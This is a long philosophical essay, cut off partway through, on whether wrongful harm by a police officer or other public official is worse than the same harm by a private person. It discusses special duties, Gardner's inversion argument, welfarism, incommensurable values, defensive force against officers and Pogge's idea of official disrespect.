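# Is harm by a public official worse than equal harm by a private person? Special duties, incommensurable values and the limits of adding up welfare

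## What does it mean to say that one of two equal harms is worse?

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether it is worse for a police officer to injure an innocent person than for a private individual to inflict the same injury. In one case, a stranger grabs an innocent passer-by and breaks her arm. In another, an on-duty police officer does the same to a different innocent passer-by. The two victims feel the same pain, take equally long to recover and lose the same wages. Both assailants act out of temper and know what they are doing, and the officer is not making an arrest or protecting anybody.

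The officer's act is official violence, meaning wrongful violence by a person acting in a public role, and the stranger's is private violence. Many people would say that the officer did something worse. The legal philosopher John Gardner defends that judgment in *Criminals in Uniform* (2012), mainly because the police have a duty to protect people from exactly this kind of injury. But people who agree that the officer's act is "worse" may mean quite different things by the word.

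### Five claims

At least five claims can hide behind the word:

1. The outcome is worse. It is a worse thing to have happened that an officer broke the arm than that a stranger did.
2. The wrong is graver. The officer violated a stronger duty than the stranger did, or an additional one.
3. The officer is more to blame.
4. The officer is liable to more punishment.
5. Prevention deserves more resources. A city should spend more to stop the officer's assault than to stop the stranger's.

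Gravity and blame are the easiest to confuse. In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka (2019) ties the seriousness of a wrong, in simple cases, to the strength of the duty it violates. Blame depends on that too, but also on the agent's state of mind, including motive, culpable ignorance and duress. If the officer broke the arm after reasonably mistaking the passer-by for an attacker, while the stranger still acted out of temper, someone who thinks the officer's wrong graver could still blame the stranger more. Gardner makes the same distinction. A very grave breach of duty may be wholly excused, although its gravity affects how good the excuse has to be and how carefully the officer should have checked the facts.

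In the original pair, the officer and the stranger have the same state of mind, so the more serious wrong should also be the more blameworthy one. Hurka treats greater guilt, greater blame and (for those who think wrongdoers deserve punishment) greater deserved punishment as signs of a more serious wrong, other things being equal. So anyone who thinks the officer is no more to blame than the stranger, all else being equal, has some reason to doubt that the officer's wrong is more serious.

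In real cases, a police officer often hurts one person while trying to help another. Hurka describes two ways to measure how serious such a wrong is. The first is by the strength of the duty the agent violated, and the second is by the difference in strength between that duty and the one the agent fulfilled by the same conduct. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils a duty of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils a duty of strength 1. The first act is more serious if we count only the duty violated, but the second is more serious if we count the difference, which is 5 rather than 4.

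Hurka accepts the gap measure for duties to do good, so a person who should have saved ten people but saved six has failed by four. For duties such as the duty not to kill, the gap measure seems too lenient. A doctor who kills one person and uses the organs to save five patients has almost as much reason to feel guilty as an ordinary murderer. Hurka proposes mixing the two measures for such duties, though he grants that someone could defend the gap measure for all duties. On the mixed view, a public purpose makes an officer's unjustified injury somewhat less serious, but by less than the good achieved would suggest.

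Two harms can differ in how bad the outcome is or in how grave the wrong is, without differing in both. Suppose a police officer and a stranger each break someone's arm, and the injuries are equally painful. Someone may think that neither outcome is worse but that the officer committed the graver wrong, by breaking a duty the stranger never had. If neighbours saw the officer do it and stopped calling the police afterwards, the outcome in the officer's case is worse because of what happens to the neighbours, but one can still think that the two victims suffered equal wrongs.

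Punishment can depend on more than how wrong an act is. A legislature might set a higher penalty for officers because their colleagues seldom report them and it wants a stronger deterrent, not because it thinks they are more to blame. Conversely, Gardner supports the English doctrine that officers face the same charges in the same courts as anyone else, and sees no conflict with the belief that an officer's act is morally worse.

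Decisions about prevention depend heavily on cost. If a sum spent on street lighting would stop ten assaults by strangers, and the same sum spent on police training would stop one assault by an officer, a council may well choose the lighting without thinking the officer's assault any less serious.

### Where a special duty might come from

Both assailants broke the duty not to injure innocent people. Philosophers call this a natural duty, one that each person owes to every other simply as a person. The case against the officer usually adds a special duty, which a person owes because of a role or relationship.

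The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* uses an example to distinguish natural duties from special obligations. A customer at a bar knows that someone has poisoned the next customer's drink. She ought to warn him. She may be the only person able to do so, but her duty is natural because anyone who sat on her stool and knew what she knows would have it too. Now suppose that she has promised to remind a friend, whenever he starts to drink, that he has given up alcohol for Lent. Nobody else acquires that duty by sitting nearby, because her promise is part of the reason it exists.

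A special duty is usually owed to a limited group. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Duties of special relationship*, contrast such duties with the constraints against torture and unjust killing, which protect anyone. Police officers do not fit this contrast well, because they owe protection to whoever is in front of them. Gardner thinks an officer who stops to ask whether the people in a derailed train belong to his own community is making a mistake. The duty is still special in its source, since a plumber on the same street does not have it.

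Consent is one possible source of the duty. Recruits apply for the job and swear an oath, so the duty should satisfy even voluntarists, who hold that people acquire special duties only by choosing to. Gardner doubts that the oath is the main basis. The oath formalizes a duty that already belongs to the role, and a recruit who crossed out the relevant line would still have to protect people, because the police force exists for that purpose.

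If an officer's special duty comes from the role, the role itself must be justified, since some roles involve vile tasks. The commandant of a Nazi concentration camp had tasks that went with the post but no moral duty to perform them. The philosopher Michael Hardimon answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an unchosen role binds only if people would accept it on reflection as meaningful, rational or good. Even a good role may not be enough. Suppose some neighbours start a monthly reading group and declare everyone in their part of town a member. The group is worthwhile, but a resident who never asked to join still seems free to stay at home. The officer, unlike the resident, took the job. Perhaps the officer's duty comes from both the good purpose of policing and the choice to join, rather than from either alone.

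Many philosophers hold that some relationships create duties by themselves. A person helps a friend because they are friends, not because a general rule about helping requires it. The officer and the passer-by have never met, so it is hard to see how they could have such a relationship, unless the one that counts is between citizen and state.

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues instead that we have the familiar special responsibilities because other people depend on us and are vulnerable to what we do. This suits policing, since people in danger rely on the police. It also makes the special duty one application of a general duty to protect the vulnerable, which Goodin extends to people outside all the standard relationships. If Goodin is right, an official's position matters only as far as people really depend on the official, and a stranger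 who was an injured hiker's only hope would have much the same duty as an officer.

### What goes into the judgment

Whether the officer's extra duty changes the overall verdict depends on what the person judging counts. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person; a broken arm lowers it through pain and lost wages. Aggregation means combining different people's gains and losses into one judgment, usually by adding them. If each broken arm lowers its victim's welfare by 10 units, two broken arms reduce total welfare by 20.

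Welfarism, in the standard definition given by the economist Amartya Sen, is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on how well off each person is in it. Sen (1979) points out in *Equality of What?* that a welfarist does not have to add up everyone's welfare, as utilitarians do, and could instead rank outcomes by the position of the worst-off person. Under either rule, if everyone ends up exactly as well off whether an officer or a stranger broke the arm, a welfarist has to call the two outcomes equally good. Sen's example of a claim that welfarism leaves out is a woman's demand for the same pay as the men who do her job. She can base the demand on doing the same work, without arguing that she would otherwise be worse off than they are.

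Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on the value of outcomes. Its most familiar version is classical utilitarianism. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a classical utilitarian condemns a broken promise for its effects on people, not for the bare fact that someone promised. But *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists consequentialism and welfarism as separate elements of utilitarianism, along with impartiality and aggregation, and a person can accept one and reject another. A consequentialist who rejects welfarism might say that an officer's attack on someone he should have protected is bad apart from the pain it causes.

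An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it. The officer's reason not to break anyone's arm himself is agent-relative. He also has an agent-neutral reason, which everyone shares, to see that fewer arms get broken, whoever breaks them. These reasons conflict if he can stop two colleagues from breaking two arms only by breaking one himself. This distinction follows Thomas Nagel, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, philosophers have drawn it in several incompatible ways.

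Special duties, as common sense understands them, give agent-relative reasons, which consequentialists have difficulty accounting for. Suppose a person can benefit either a friend or, very slightly more, a stranger. Ignoring long-run effects on the friendship, a consequentialist who counts only the benefits has to favour the stranger, but most people would help the friend. Consequentialists can still say that friends should look after each other, and that officers should take special responsibility for public safety, because things go better that way. But these duties are derivative, and each lapses whenever breaking it would do more good.

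### Putting a number on "worse"

If the officer's assault counts for more than the stranger's, a multiplier, w, expresses how much more. With w = 1 the two assaults count the same, and with w = 1.5 two assaults by officers count as much as three by strangers.

People who agree on how much worse the officer's assault is may disagree about why. If a broken arm reduces each victim's welfare by 10 units, and news of the officer's assault frightens other residents, reducing their welfare by 5 units in all, then the officer's assault does 15 units of harm and the stranger's does 10. A welfarist will accept the ratio of 1.5 without giving the officer's status any importance of its own, because the extra weight comes entirely from the residents' fear. Intrinsic weight is any weight the wrong has apart from such effects. One can test for it by imagining that the officer was on duty in plain clothes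 and that nobody, including the victim, ever learns he was an officer. Anyone who still thinks his assault is worse than the stranger's gives it intrinsic weight.

Outside a thought experiment, it is harder to separate how much harm an act does from how wrong it is. John Stuart Mill remarked that few things hurt people more than being failed, in an hour of need, by something they habitually relied on. If Mill was right, an officer's victim will often suffer more than a stranger's, and the intuition that the officer's act is worse may partly be a response to that extra suffering. An analyst also risks counting public fear twice by listing it as a separate harm and then applying a multiplier that already reflects it.

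Using a multiplier also requires a common scale. Two things are incommensurable if no common scale measures them, and incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Usage varies, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, as revised in 2025, applies "incommensurable" to things that are incomparable in this sense, whereas an earlier version of the entry reserved the word for the lack of a scale that shows how much better one thing is.

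Someone may be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but find it senseless to ask how much better. Similarly, a person may be sure that one official assault is worse than one private assault but have no idea whether it is worse than three. If the two harms were incomparable, that person could not even rank one against the other. Hurka thinks intuition supports at least rough numbers, since the duty not to murder is surely more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise. There seems to be no comparably obvious figure for how much worse an assault by an officer is than one by a stranger.

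The lack of a numerical weight for official violence matters when a government has to choose a policy. Suppose a city council is considering extra night patrols. It expects them to prevent three broken arms a year at the hands of strangers and to cause one at the hands of an officer, with no other effects worth counting. Adding up injuries favours the patrols by three to one. If each official assault counts as much as w private ones, the patrols are worthwhile only if w is below 3. More generally, a policy that prevents n private assaults and causes m official ones passes when n is greater than w × m. A councillor who gives official violence lexical priority will vote against the patrols, because on that view no number of private assaults could outweigh a single official one. A councillor who is certain that the official assault is worse, but not how much worse, cannot use this formula to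 decide.

Agent-relative reasons complicate the vote further. The councillors will not break anyone's arm themselves, so a reason not to commit violence oneself does not obviously apply to them. But they would be sending out the officer who does it on the city's behalf, and if they refuse, strangers will break three arms that the patrols would have protected.

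## Is it worse to be harmed by someone whose duty was to protect you?

Gardner argues mainly from killings, though he means his conclusion to cover injuries, sexual exploitation, false arrests and other abuses by officers on duty. He says that everyone has a moral duty not to kill, and that police officers have a further duty to protect people from killers. An officer who kills someone he ought to have protected does the opposite of what this further duty requires, which Gardner calls an inversion of the duty. He adds that, all else being equal, a breach is graver the further the act lies from what duty requires. Nothing lies further from protecting someone's life than taking it, so in this respect killings by the police are among the gravest possible.

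Suppose a gang attacks a man in the street and he dies. An officer who drove to the scene as fast as she could but arrived too late may not have breached any duty. An officer who heard the call but finished his lunch before responding probably did, though how badly he failed depends on how much protection people can expect from the police, which is open to argument. If an officer joined the attack and struck the fatal blow, we can judge how badly he failed without settling that question.

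Gardner gives the example of a gunman who wore a police uniform when he killed many young people on the Norwegian island of Utøya in 2011. One survivor was appalled that he had dressed as a symbol of safety. Wearing the uniform did not give him an officer's duties, but her reaction shows what people expect of a real officer. This expectation is about how officers ought to behave, so it survives even where they routinely behave badly. Officers who act like gangsters keep their special legal powers, so they are still officers and still have the duty to protect people.

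The duty is a moral one, and Gardner thinks it comes with the job whether or not the law reflects it. He can therefore accept, as a statement of American law, the Supreme Court's 2005 ruling that police officers have no constitutional duty to protect a person from harm (Prindle Institute, 2022).

A more serious objection would be that the police do not exist to protect people. The sociologist Egon Bittner argued that the core of police work is dealing with problems that may require force to solve. On that view, an officer who beats an innocent person misuses force but does not obviously act against the purpose of policing. Ford (2022) replies in *Restraining Police Use of Lethal Force and the Moral Problem of Militarization* that Bittner has confused the means of policing with its end, which is mainly to preserve public safety. If Ford is right, Gardner has the premise he needs, which is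 that the police exist to protect people.

### Parents, spouses and librarians

Police officers have a duty to protect the public, parents to protect their children, and spouses to protect each other. Gardner therefore puts a killing by an officer in the same class, in this respect, as a killing by the victim's mother or husband.

This comparison gives a reason to think the wrong is worse, but the reason does not depend on public authority, since a mother holds no public office. By the same reasoning, a private bodyguard who beats his client does something worse than a stranger who beats the same person. A librarian employed by the local council does hold a public post, but if he punches a borrower, the duty to protect gives us no reason to think his wrong worse than a stranger's, because protecting borrowers from assault is not part of his job.

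Gardner accepts this limit. He says he is describing the moral position of police officers as police officers, not as public servants, and he extends it to prison guards, immigration staff and tax inspectors only so far as their work resembles policing. He firmly opposes privatizing the police, but in this chapter he assumes without argument that they should be public. So a multiplier for official violence that is based on Gardner's account should also cover some private protectors and exclude some officials.

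The chapter is partly a reply to the legal theorist Malcolm Thorburn, who complained that the traditional English view, on which officials answer to the ordinary law like anyone else, leaves nothing special about public service. Gardner answers that becoming a police officer does bring special duties, but so does taking on any other role, such as architect or foster parent. He accuses Thorburn of believing in one morality for the authorities and another for everybody else.

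In *Policing and public office*, Thorburn (2020) rejects the accusation. He argues that officers are set apart by the office they occupy. Its powers do not belong to them personally, and they may use them only for the purposes of the office. A private citizen who makes a lawful arrest in an emergency briefly occupies the same office. Thorburn's account is mainly about what makes police force permissible, so it does not establish how grave wrongful police force is. It does allow for a separate complaint about force used in the public's name, which a mother's victim could not make.

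An officer's duty may not closely resemble a parent's. Gardner himself says that the two have different bases, since a parent, unlike an officer, is supposed to put her own people first. A small child also depends on a parent for nearly everything, often with no substitute available, whereas an officer shares responsibility for a whole city with many colleagues, and no resident can insist that one of them stand outside her door all night. Ford adds that officers lose their special duties when they leave their jurisdiction, so a London constable who punches a waiter while on holiday in Spain presumably does not invert a special duty. A mother still has her special duties to her child when she is abroad.

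If the gravity of a wrong depends on the strength of the duty, as Hurka holds, these differences suggest that a killing by an officer is graver than one by a stranger and less grave than one by a parent. But the differences matter less than they seem to. Limited time and other people's needs prevent an officer from guarding everyone, but they don't make it harder for him to refrain from attacking the person in front of him.

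### The rule of law and the last line of protection

Gardner's second ground has no parallel in the family. As officers of the law, police have a duty to uphold the rule of law, the ideal that everyone is ruled by the law and answers to it. Most people have no such duty, and in Gardner's view most do not even have a general moral duty to obey the law. An officer who breaks the law falls far short of upholding it, so she commits a serious breach of duty even if the law is stupid.

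Breaching this duty adds to the wrong of an assault, but the added wrong has little to do with the victim, since an officer who cheats on his taxes breaches the same duty. Some wrongful injuries do not breach this duty. Gardner thinks that if a court properly accepts an officer's defence, such as mistake or self-defence, the officer did not act illegally in the relevant sense.

An officer can also fail to uphold the rule of law without breaking any law, by treating some people as less entitled to protection than others. The police must protect looters from shopkeepers and burglars from angry householders, as well as protecting shopkeepers from looters, because the rule of law leaves nobody outside the law's protection. An officer who thinks he works for decent people and not for criminals has already gone wrong, even if he hasn't hit anyone.

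A third reason is that some victims have nobody else to turn to. Gardner argues that a protector's duty is more stringent, and violating it is worse, when the protector is in practice the victim's last source of protection. His examples include children whom one parent abuses while the other ignores it, and spouses whose abusers have gradually cut them off from outside help. This applies especially to the police, whose job includes protecting people when their family or neighbourhood fails to.

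Gardner accepts that any killer who finds his victim in a lonely place leaves her with nobody to turn to, and says that this is why his point concerns the police as an institution. He uses two London cases to contrast the institution with an officer acting alone. In one, an officer at the 2009 G20 protests pushed Ian Tomlinson, a passer-by, from behind, and Tomlinson died soon afterwards. An inquest found that Tomlinson was unlawfully killed, but a court later acquitted the officer of manslaughter. Gardner hopes that this officer acted on his own and not for the force.

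In July 2005, two weeks after bombers attacked London's transport system, police officers mistook Jean Charles de Menezes, a commuter, for a suicide bomber. They held him down at Stockwell tube station and shot him dead at close range. As far as Gardner can tell, they acted together and more or less followed their operational guidelines. Nobody prosecuted the individual officers, though a court convicted the Metropolitan Police of a health and safety offence. Gardner finds this death in one respect even more troubling than Tomlinson's, because the harm came from a whole system that was supposed to protect de Menezes.

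The police are everyone's last line of protection only where the rule of law prevails. It does not prevail where the police systematically attack people, so this aggravating condition seems to be absent in the worst cases. Gardner replies that people with a duty to uphold an ideal cannot plead, in mitigation, that nobody is upholding it, which seems right. Still, this reason for judging harm by the police to be worse depends heavily on circumstances. If an officer breaks a passer-by's arm in a fit of temper and his colleagues arrest him within the hour, the victim could still get help from the police.

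### Justified and still a breach

The officers who killed de Menezes believed that they were saving a train full of people. Gardner argues that this does not cancel whatever was especially bad about a killing by the police, and he draws his reason from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. An officer at Auschwitz orders Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and says he will send both to their deaths if she refuses. She gives up her daughter.

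Sophie's case counts against philosophers who hold that a justified act cannot breach a duty, and against those who hold that an act cannot breach a duty if it was the only way to perform another. She was justified in saving her son, and she could not have saved him any other way. She still had a duty to protect her daughter, and she took part in sending her to exactly the death a mother should protect a child from. Part of the officer's cruelty was making her do it. If being justified meant that she had breached no duty, it would be hard to explain why he had found such an effective way to destroy her as a parent.

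A philosopher who rejects breaches of this kind could say that Sophie's horror is a natural response to a terrible loss and does not show that she failed in any duty. But her horror seems to be partly about what she herself did, unlike the grief of a parent whose child was killed by a falling tree. It is less clear that this difference shows she breached a duty.

The Stockwell officers were in a weaker position than Sophie. No conflict of duties forced them to kill de Menezes, who threatened nobody. They can say only that they were trying to do their duty and had the facts wrong. That is at best an excuse, and a breach this grave needs an especially good one.

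Under English law, a person who kills in the honest but mistaken belief that he is defending others has a defence, even if the belief was unreasonable. Gardner thinks this is far too generous to anybody, especially the police. He would like courts to hold police officers to a higher standard of judgment and self-control than other people, even though they would face the same charge in the same court.

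In *Reparations for Police Killings*, the political philosopher Jennifer Page uses a different argument to reach a related conclusion about excused killings. She distinguishes whether an officer acted reasonably, given the evidence, from whether the person killed had actually done anything to lose the right not to be killed. Suppose a serial killer is terrorizing a town. Nobody knows he has an identical twin, who has car trouble there. A resident who mistakes the twin for the killer and shoots him acts reasonably but still wrongs him. Page argues that a city owes an apology and compensation to the family of someone its officers reasonably but mistakenly kill, just as a person who takes someone else's raincoat by honest mistake has to give it back.

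This supports Gardner's claim that a blameless killing can still be a wrong, but not his claim that the wrong is worse when an officer commits it, because the resident in Page's example is a private person.

### Does distance from duty measure gravity?

The plausible-sounding principle that acts are worse the further they lie from duty requires a way to measure that distance. One obvious measure is the gap between what happened and what should have happened. Hurka accepts this measure for duties to do good, and protecting people is such a duty. But whether an officer stands by while a gang kills a man or kills the man himself, one man is dead who should be alive. The gap is the same in both cases, even though the officer who kills does the opposite of what his duty requires.

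Consequentialists face the same difficulty. Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, begins from the natural idea that an act is more wrong the worse its consequences are than those of the right act. If the available acts have values of 100, 99 and 0, choosing the one worth 0 is more wrong than choosing the one worth 99. Standing by and killing would both have a value of 0, so they would be equally wrong. Gustafsson then defends a version in which the difficulty of doing better also matters. That might make the officer who kills act more wrongly than the officer who stands by, since it is usually easier to refrain from killing than to fight off a gang. But it would not make a killing by an officer more wrong than one by a stranger, because refraining is just as easy for the stranger.

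Perhaps, then, distance has to do with the difference between killing someone and letting him die. But a critic could object that Gardner counts one death twice. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the duty not to kill has a strength of 100 and an officer's duty to protect has a strength of 20. A stranger who kills commits a wrong of gravity 100, and an officer who idly lets someone die commits a wrong of gravity 20. An officer who kills breaches both duties, so if the strengths simply add up, his wrong has a gravity of 120.

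Inversion is supposed to add more than that. On this view, breaching the duty to protect by killing is graver than breaching it by idleness, so it counts for, say, 40 instead of 20, and the total rises to 140. But the extra 20 seems to reflect only the fact that the officer killed the man rather than let him die, and we already counted that in the first 100.

A sceptic might say that even 120 is too high. If a woman poisons another customer's drink, we condemn her for poisoning him, and few people would add that she failed to warn him. Similarly, when the officer was the only danger, it is a little odd to say that he failed to protect his victim from himself.

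I suspect most readers will feel that this goes too far, because it would apply equally to parents. A father who drowns his daughter does something worse than a stranger who drowns her, and it does not seem odd to explain this by saying that he was her father and should have kept her safe. One act can wrong a person in two ways. A trustee who steals from an orphan's fund commits theft and also breaches his duty as trustee, although the money is lost only once. Gardner can therefore give up the claim that inversion itself makes a wrong graver and rely on the breach of two duties. He could still conclude that the officer's wrong is graver, but by a smaller margin, and he could not say how large that margin is.

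There is also some reason to be careful with the intuition itself. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff found that many people choosing between safety products, such as airbags, will accept less protection overall to avoid a tiny chance that the product itself will hurt them. An airbag has no moral duties, so this aversion cannot be a response to a breach of duty. If people react to the police in a similar way, some of what they feel about violent officers might have the same source.

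In the same research, the aversion shrank when the product failed to act, which fits Gardner's distinction between failing and inverting. It also shrank when people were choosing for someone else, and under other conditions that dampened emotion. These findings don't show that the reaction is a mistake. *Betrayal Aversion Is Reasonable* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2005) defends it as a possibly sensible rule, in response to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of how moral rules of thumb misfire. But people can feel something similar about consumer goods, and anyone who relies on the bare feeling that betrayal by a protector is worse should take that into account.

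### When the victim poses a threat

The victims discussed so far were innocent, but many people whom the police shoot are threatening somebody. It would be strange to say that an officer inverts his duty to a gunman by stopping him from firing into a crowd. Gardner thinks the duty to protect probably works here like the ordinary duty not to kill, in that people who are morally implicated in a threat lose some of their protection. If de Menezes had been about to set off a bomb, the officers' duty to protect him would have lapsed to the extent that stopping him was urgent and the force was necessary and proportionate.

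Bystanders and hostages keep their protection. If an air force pilot on policing duties shoots down a hijacked airliner to stop the hijackers from crashing it into a building, he breaches a serious duty to the passengers, though Gardner thinks he could be justified. The argument applies fully only to victims who did nothing to forfeit protection, so it covers fewer police killings than it might seem to.

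Those victims are not always easy to identify. In October 2020 the family of Walter Wallace Jr. called for help during his mental health crisis, and officers in Philadelphia killed him when he did not drop a knife. Jones reports in *Police Obligations to Aggressors with Mental Illness* that police in the United States fatally shoot about 1,000 people a year, more than one in five of them in such a crisis. Under the traditional legal approach, a person's illness does not affect whether deadly force against him is justified. Other theorists hold that a wholly innocent attacker keeps his right not to be attacked. Jones thinks this helps too few people, because mental illness usually reduces culpability without removing it. Jones argues that reduced culpability and greater vulnerability together entitle a person to extra protection. If Jones is right, an officer may owe considerable protection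 even to a man with a knife, and Gardner needs to explain more fully what he means by moral implication in a threat.

Chang (2019), in *When may police kill in self-defence?*, argues that an officer's duty to protect narrows her own right of self-defence. Officers must accept some risks that a civilian could refuse. And because harming someone to whom one owes a special duty is a greater wrong, an officer must give more weight than a civilian would to the chance that the person she faces is innocent, or not responsible for the threat.

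Ford agrees that officers owe more restraint and must run greater risks, but argues that their role also gives them permissions that private people lack. In one case, a bomber is travelling by motorbike to a town a day away with a device that will explode only when she arrives. An officer at a rural checkpoint recognizes her, she flees, and he has no other way to stop her and little hope that anyone else will. She is no immediate danger to anyone, so the usual rules of self-defence would not permit him to shoot. Ford thinks he may shoot, because letting her go would be negligent.

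These claims are compatible. An officer needs a stronger justification than a private person does for harming someone under her protection, and her duties to everyone else sometimes provide one. Gardner defends a stricter standard for each use of force against a person who still has a claim to protection, which doesn't imply that the police may use force on fewer occasions than other people.

### Defensive force against officers

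If an officer's assault is worse than a stranger's, one might expect people to be at least as free to resist it. In *When May We Kill Government Agents?*, the philosopher Jason Brennan defends the parity thesis, which holds that whenever it is permissible to kill a civilian to defend oneself or others against that civilian's unjust acts, it is also permissible to kill a government official who acts the same way. He rejects the common view that officials of a democracy have a special immunity while doing their jobs.

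Brennan argues from pairs of cases, which he summarizes in *In Defense of Defensive Violence against Government Agents*. In one case, a masked man starts shooting at children in a park, and a bystander named Ann kills him. In the matching case, a police officer stops a minivan driven by an unarmed woman with three children in the back and starts shooting at the windows, and Ann kills the officer. Most people think Ann may kill the masked man, and Brennan sees nothing in the officer's job that could make the second case different. He argues that appointing someone to an office does not give Ann's neighbours the power to take away her right to defend people. He limits his thesis to defence against immediate threats and does not argue for punishing officials or using violence to change the law.

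Brennan's view is compatible with Gardner's because they compare different things. Brennan compares what other people may do to a dangerous official with what they may do to a dangerous civilian, while Gardner compares the wrongs that the official and the civilian commit. A role can give its holder extra duties without giving him extra protection when he breaks them, so Brennan need not deny that the role matters morally. He claims only that killing an official is at least as easy to justify as killing a civilian, and leaves open whether it is easier. Chang's paper, according to its subtitle, argues against moral parity between officers and civilians who kill in self-defence. Brennan could accept that conclusion without giving up his own.

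Both arguments do bear on how much defensive force is proportionate. Suppose Ann can stop a stranger from breaking someone's arm only by breaking both of the stranger's arms, and this is slightly too much force. Now suppose the attacker is instead an officer who has no justification for breaking the arm. If proportionality depends only on the injury Ann prevents, she may not break both of the officer's arms either. If it also depends on how grave the wrong is, someone who accepts Gardner's argument has some reason to think she may.

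## Does misuse of public authority add a wrong of its own?

A tax inspector has a legal power to enter business premises and examine the books. Suppose he uses it to get into a café after closing time and then breaks the owner's arm over an old grudge. Protecting café owners from assault isn't part of his job, so Gardner's duty to protect gives little reason to think this is worse than the same attack by a burglar. Many people would still think it worse, because the owner was legally required to let him in.

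Philosophers have given at least four accounts of what public power might add to the wrong. On the first, the inspector acted in the citizens' name. On the second, he had the owner at his mercy. On the third, he treated her as someone who counts for less, and the state's authority backed the insult. On the fourth, he used political organization against a person it exists to serve.

Five cases help to separate these accounts. In each of them the victim is innocent and ends up with a broken arm.

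- A police officer on leave, in ordinary clothes, breaks a man's arm in a quarrel over a parking space. He never mentions his job.
- An impostor in a police uniform he bought online stops a driver, orders her out of her car and breaks her arm.
- A guard breaks a prisoner's arm. He works for a private company that runs the prison under a government contract.
- A gang governs a district that the police have abandoned. It collects taxes and settles disputes, and one of its enforcers breaks a shopkeeper's arm.
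- A statute bars a religious minority from public parks and tells the police to remove them by force. An officer follows the order exactly and breaks a woman's arm as he carries her out.

### Acting in the citizens' name

In *La importancia internacional de los derechos humanos*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge compares a beating in a bar, perhaps after drinks and an argument, with a police officer's beating of a suspect in jail. The man in the bar may be seriously hurt, but Pogge thinks we would call only the suspect's beating a human rights violation. He infers that a human rights violation has to be official in some sense.

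Pogge (1995), in *How should human rights be conceived?*, explains this by treating human rights as claims about how a society should be organized. If something is a human right, every society ought to give all its members secure access to it, as far as is feasible. A society that fails to do so shows "official disrespect" for the right, especially if the threat comes from people in political authority. Members who don't do what they reasonably can to reform such a society help impose unjust institutions on others, which violates a duty not to harm. Pogge rejects the alternative explanation, that human rights are simply rights against governments, because it lets private people off too easily. It would mean that rich and influential citizens of a dictatorship had no duty, based on the victims' human rights, to do anything about their government's crimes.

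*Is Global Poverty a Crime against Humanity?* (Blunt 2015) explains that official disrespect extends beyond official violence to the conduct of militias that work informally for a state, and to a state's tacit consent when it does nothing about private groups. Official disrespect can also persist when violence falls. If people become too frightened to criticize the government, the police will have fewer critics to beat, but Pogge does not count that as an improvement.

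Pogge's *World Poverty and Human Rights* directs the demand for protection at both officials and the people in whose name they act. This suggests a reason to treat official violence differently from private violence. Suppose the officers at one police station routinely beat suspects. The city's residents pay the officers' wages, and most residents voted for the mayor who defends them. It is harder for a resident to say that these beatings have nothing to do with him than to say the same of a fight between strangers.

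Uwe Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, denies that responsibility passes from a government to its citizens in this way. If a government unjustly decides to kill one of its citizens, he argues, it would be absurd to say that the victim and his compatriots bear primary responsibility for the murder. Steinhoff was attacking Pogge's claims about world poverty, but his example applies directly to police violence. The passer-by whose arm the officer broke would usually be a citizen too, so the officer acted in her name as much as anyone's. If citizens were responsible for whatever officials do in their name, she would share responsibility for her own injury.

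Steinhoff also compares citizens to a client who gives his lawyer a power of attorney to settle a legal matter. The lawyer threatens people at gunpoint until they sign contracts that favour the client. If the client had no reason to expect this, he is not responsible for it, although he should fire her once he finds out. Citizens have much less control over their governments than the client has over his lawyer. Steinhoff also quotes John Locke, who wrote that the people never gave their governors the power to do an unjust thing and are guilty of it only as far as they abet it.

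Some citizens are still responsible. Steinhoff accepts that people who vote for a known war criminal can share in his guilt, and the voters who knowingly re-elected the mayor may be in a similar position. If Page is right about what cities owe to victims' families, residents may also be implicated in a weaker way, by having to pay compensation without having done anything wrong. They may even have a complaint against the officer, because he misused a power he held on their behalf. But that complaint is about what he did to them, and it is hard to see how it makes the broken arm a graver wrong to the passer-by.

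Alì (2016), in *Institutional Interpretation of Human Rights. Critical Remarks*, argues that official disrespect is also an inadequate test of whether someone has violated human rights. In one of Alì's examples, private citizens torture a man in a country whose institutions protect people well, and the authorities catch and punish the torturers. On Pogge's theory, nobody violated the man's human right not to be tortured, a conclusion the man would find strange. In another example, violent gangs operate in a poor country during a civil war. The government is doing everything it can, so it shows no official disrespect, yet the gangs seem to be violating human rights. Alì concludes that official disrespect is sufficient for a human rights violation but not necessary. Pogge had already conceded part of this by 2011, when he wrote that he should not have denied that individuals can violate human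 rights directly.

Alì's discussion of a stolen car is more relevant to how serious the wrong is. Pogge had contrasted a thief who takes someone's car with a government that confiscates it arbitrarily, and he considered only the confiscation a human rights violation. Alì replies that both violate the owner's right to property, and that the government may also violate her right to equality before the law. On this account, the government's official status aggravates a wrong that anyone could commit. This resembles the view that a violent officer breaches two duties where a stranger breaches one.

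The car example also shows why Pogge's category is a poor guide to how serious a wrong is. On his original view, arbitrarily confiscating a car is a human rights violation and a husband's fatal beating of his wife is not, yet the beating is clearly worse. Classing a wrong as "official" helps us judge how well a society is run, but official wrongs can be trivial as well as terrible.

### Having nobody to turn to

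A woman in Ferguson, Missouri, called 911 to report that her boyfriend was beating her. The police learned that he had no legal right to live in the house and jailed her for violating her occupancy permit. In *The Problem of State Violence*, the law professor Paul Butler (2022) lists this among many abuses by American police. Anyone who heard about her case might hesitate to call for help.

Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom offers one way to describe her position. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that people are unfree when somebody can interfere in their choices without having to take their interests or opinions into account. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, since the master could change his mind. Private people can dominate others, as some husbands and employers do. A state can protect people from them, but if nobody controls the state,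 it dominates people itself.

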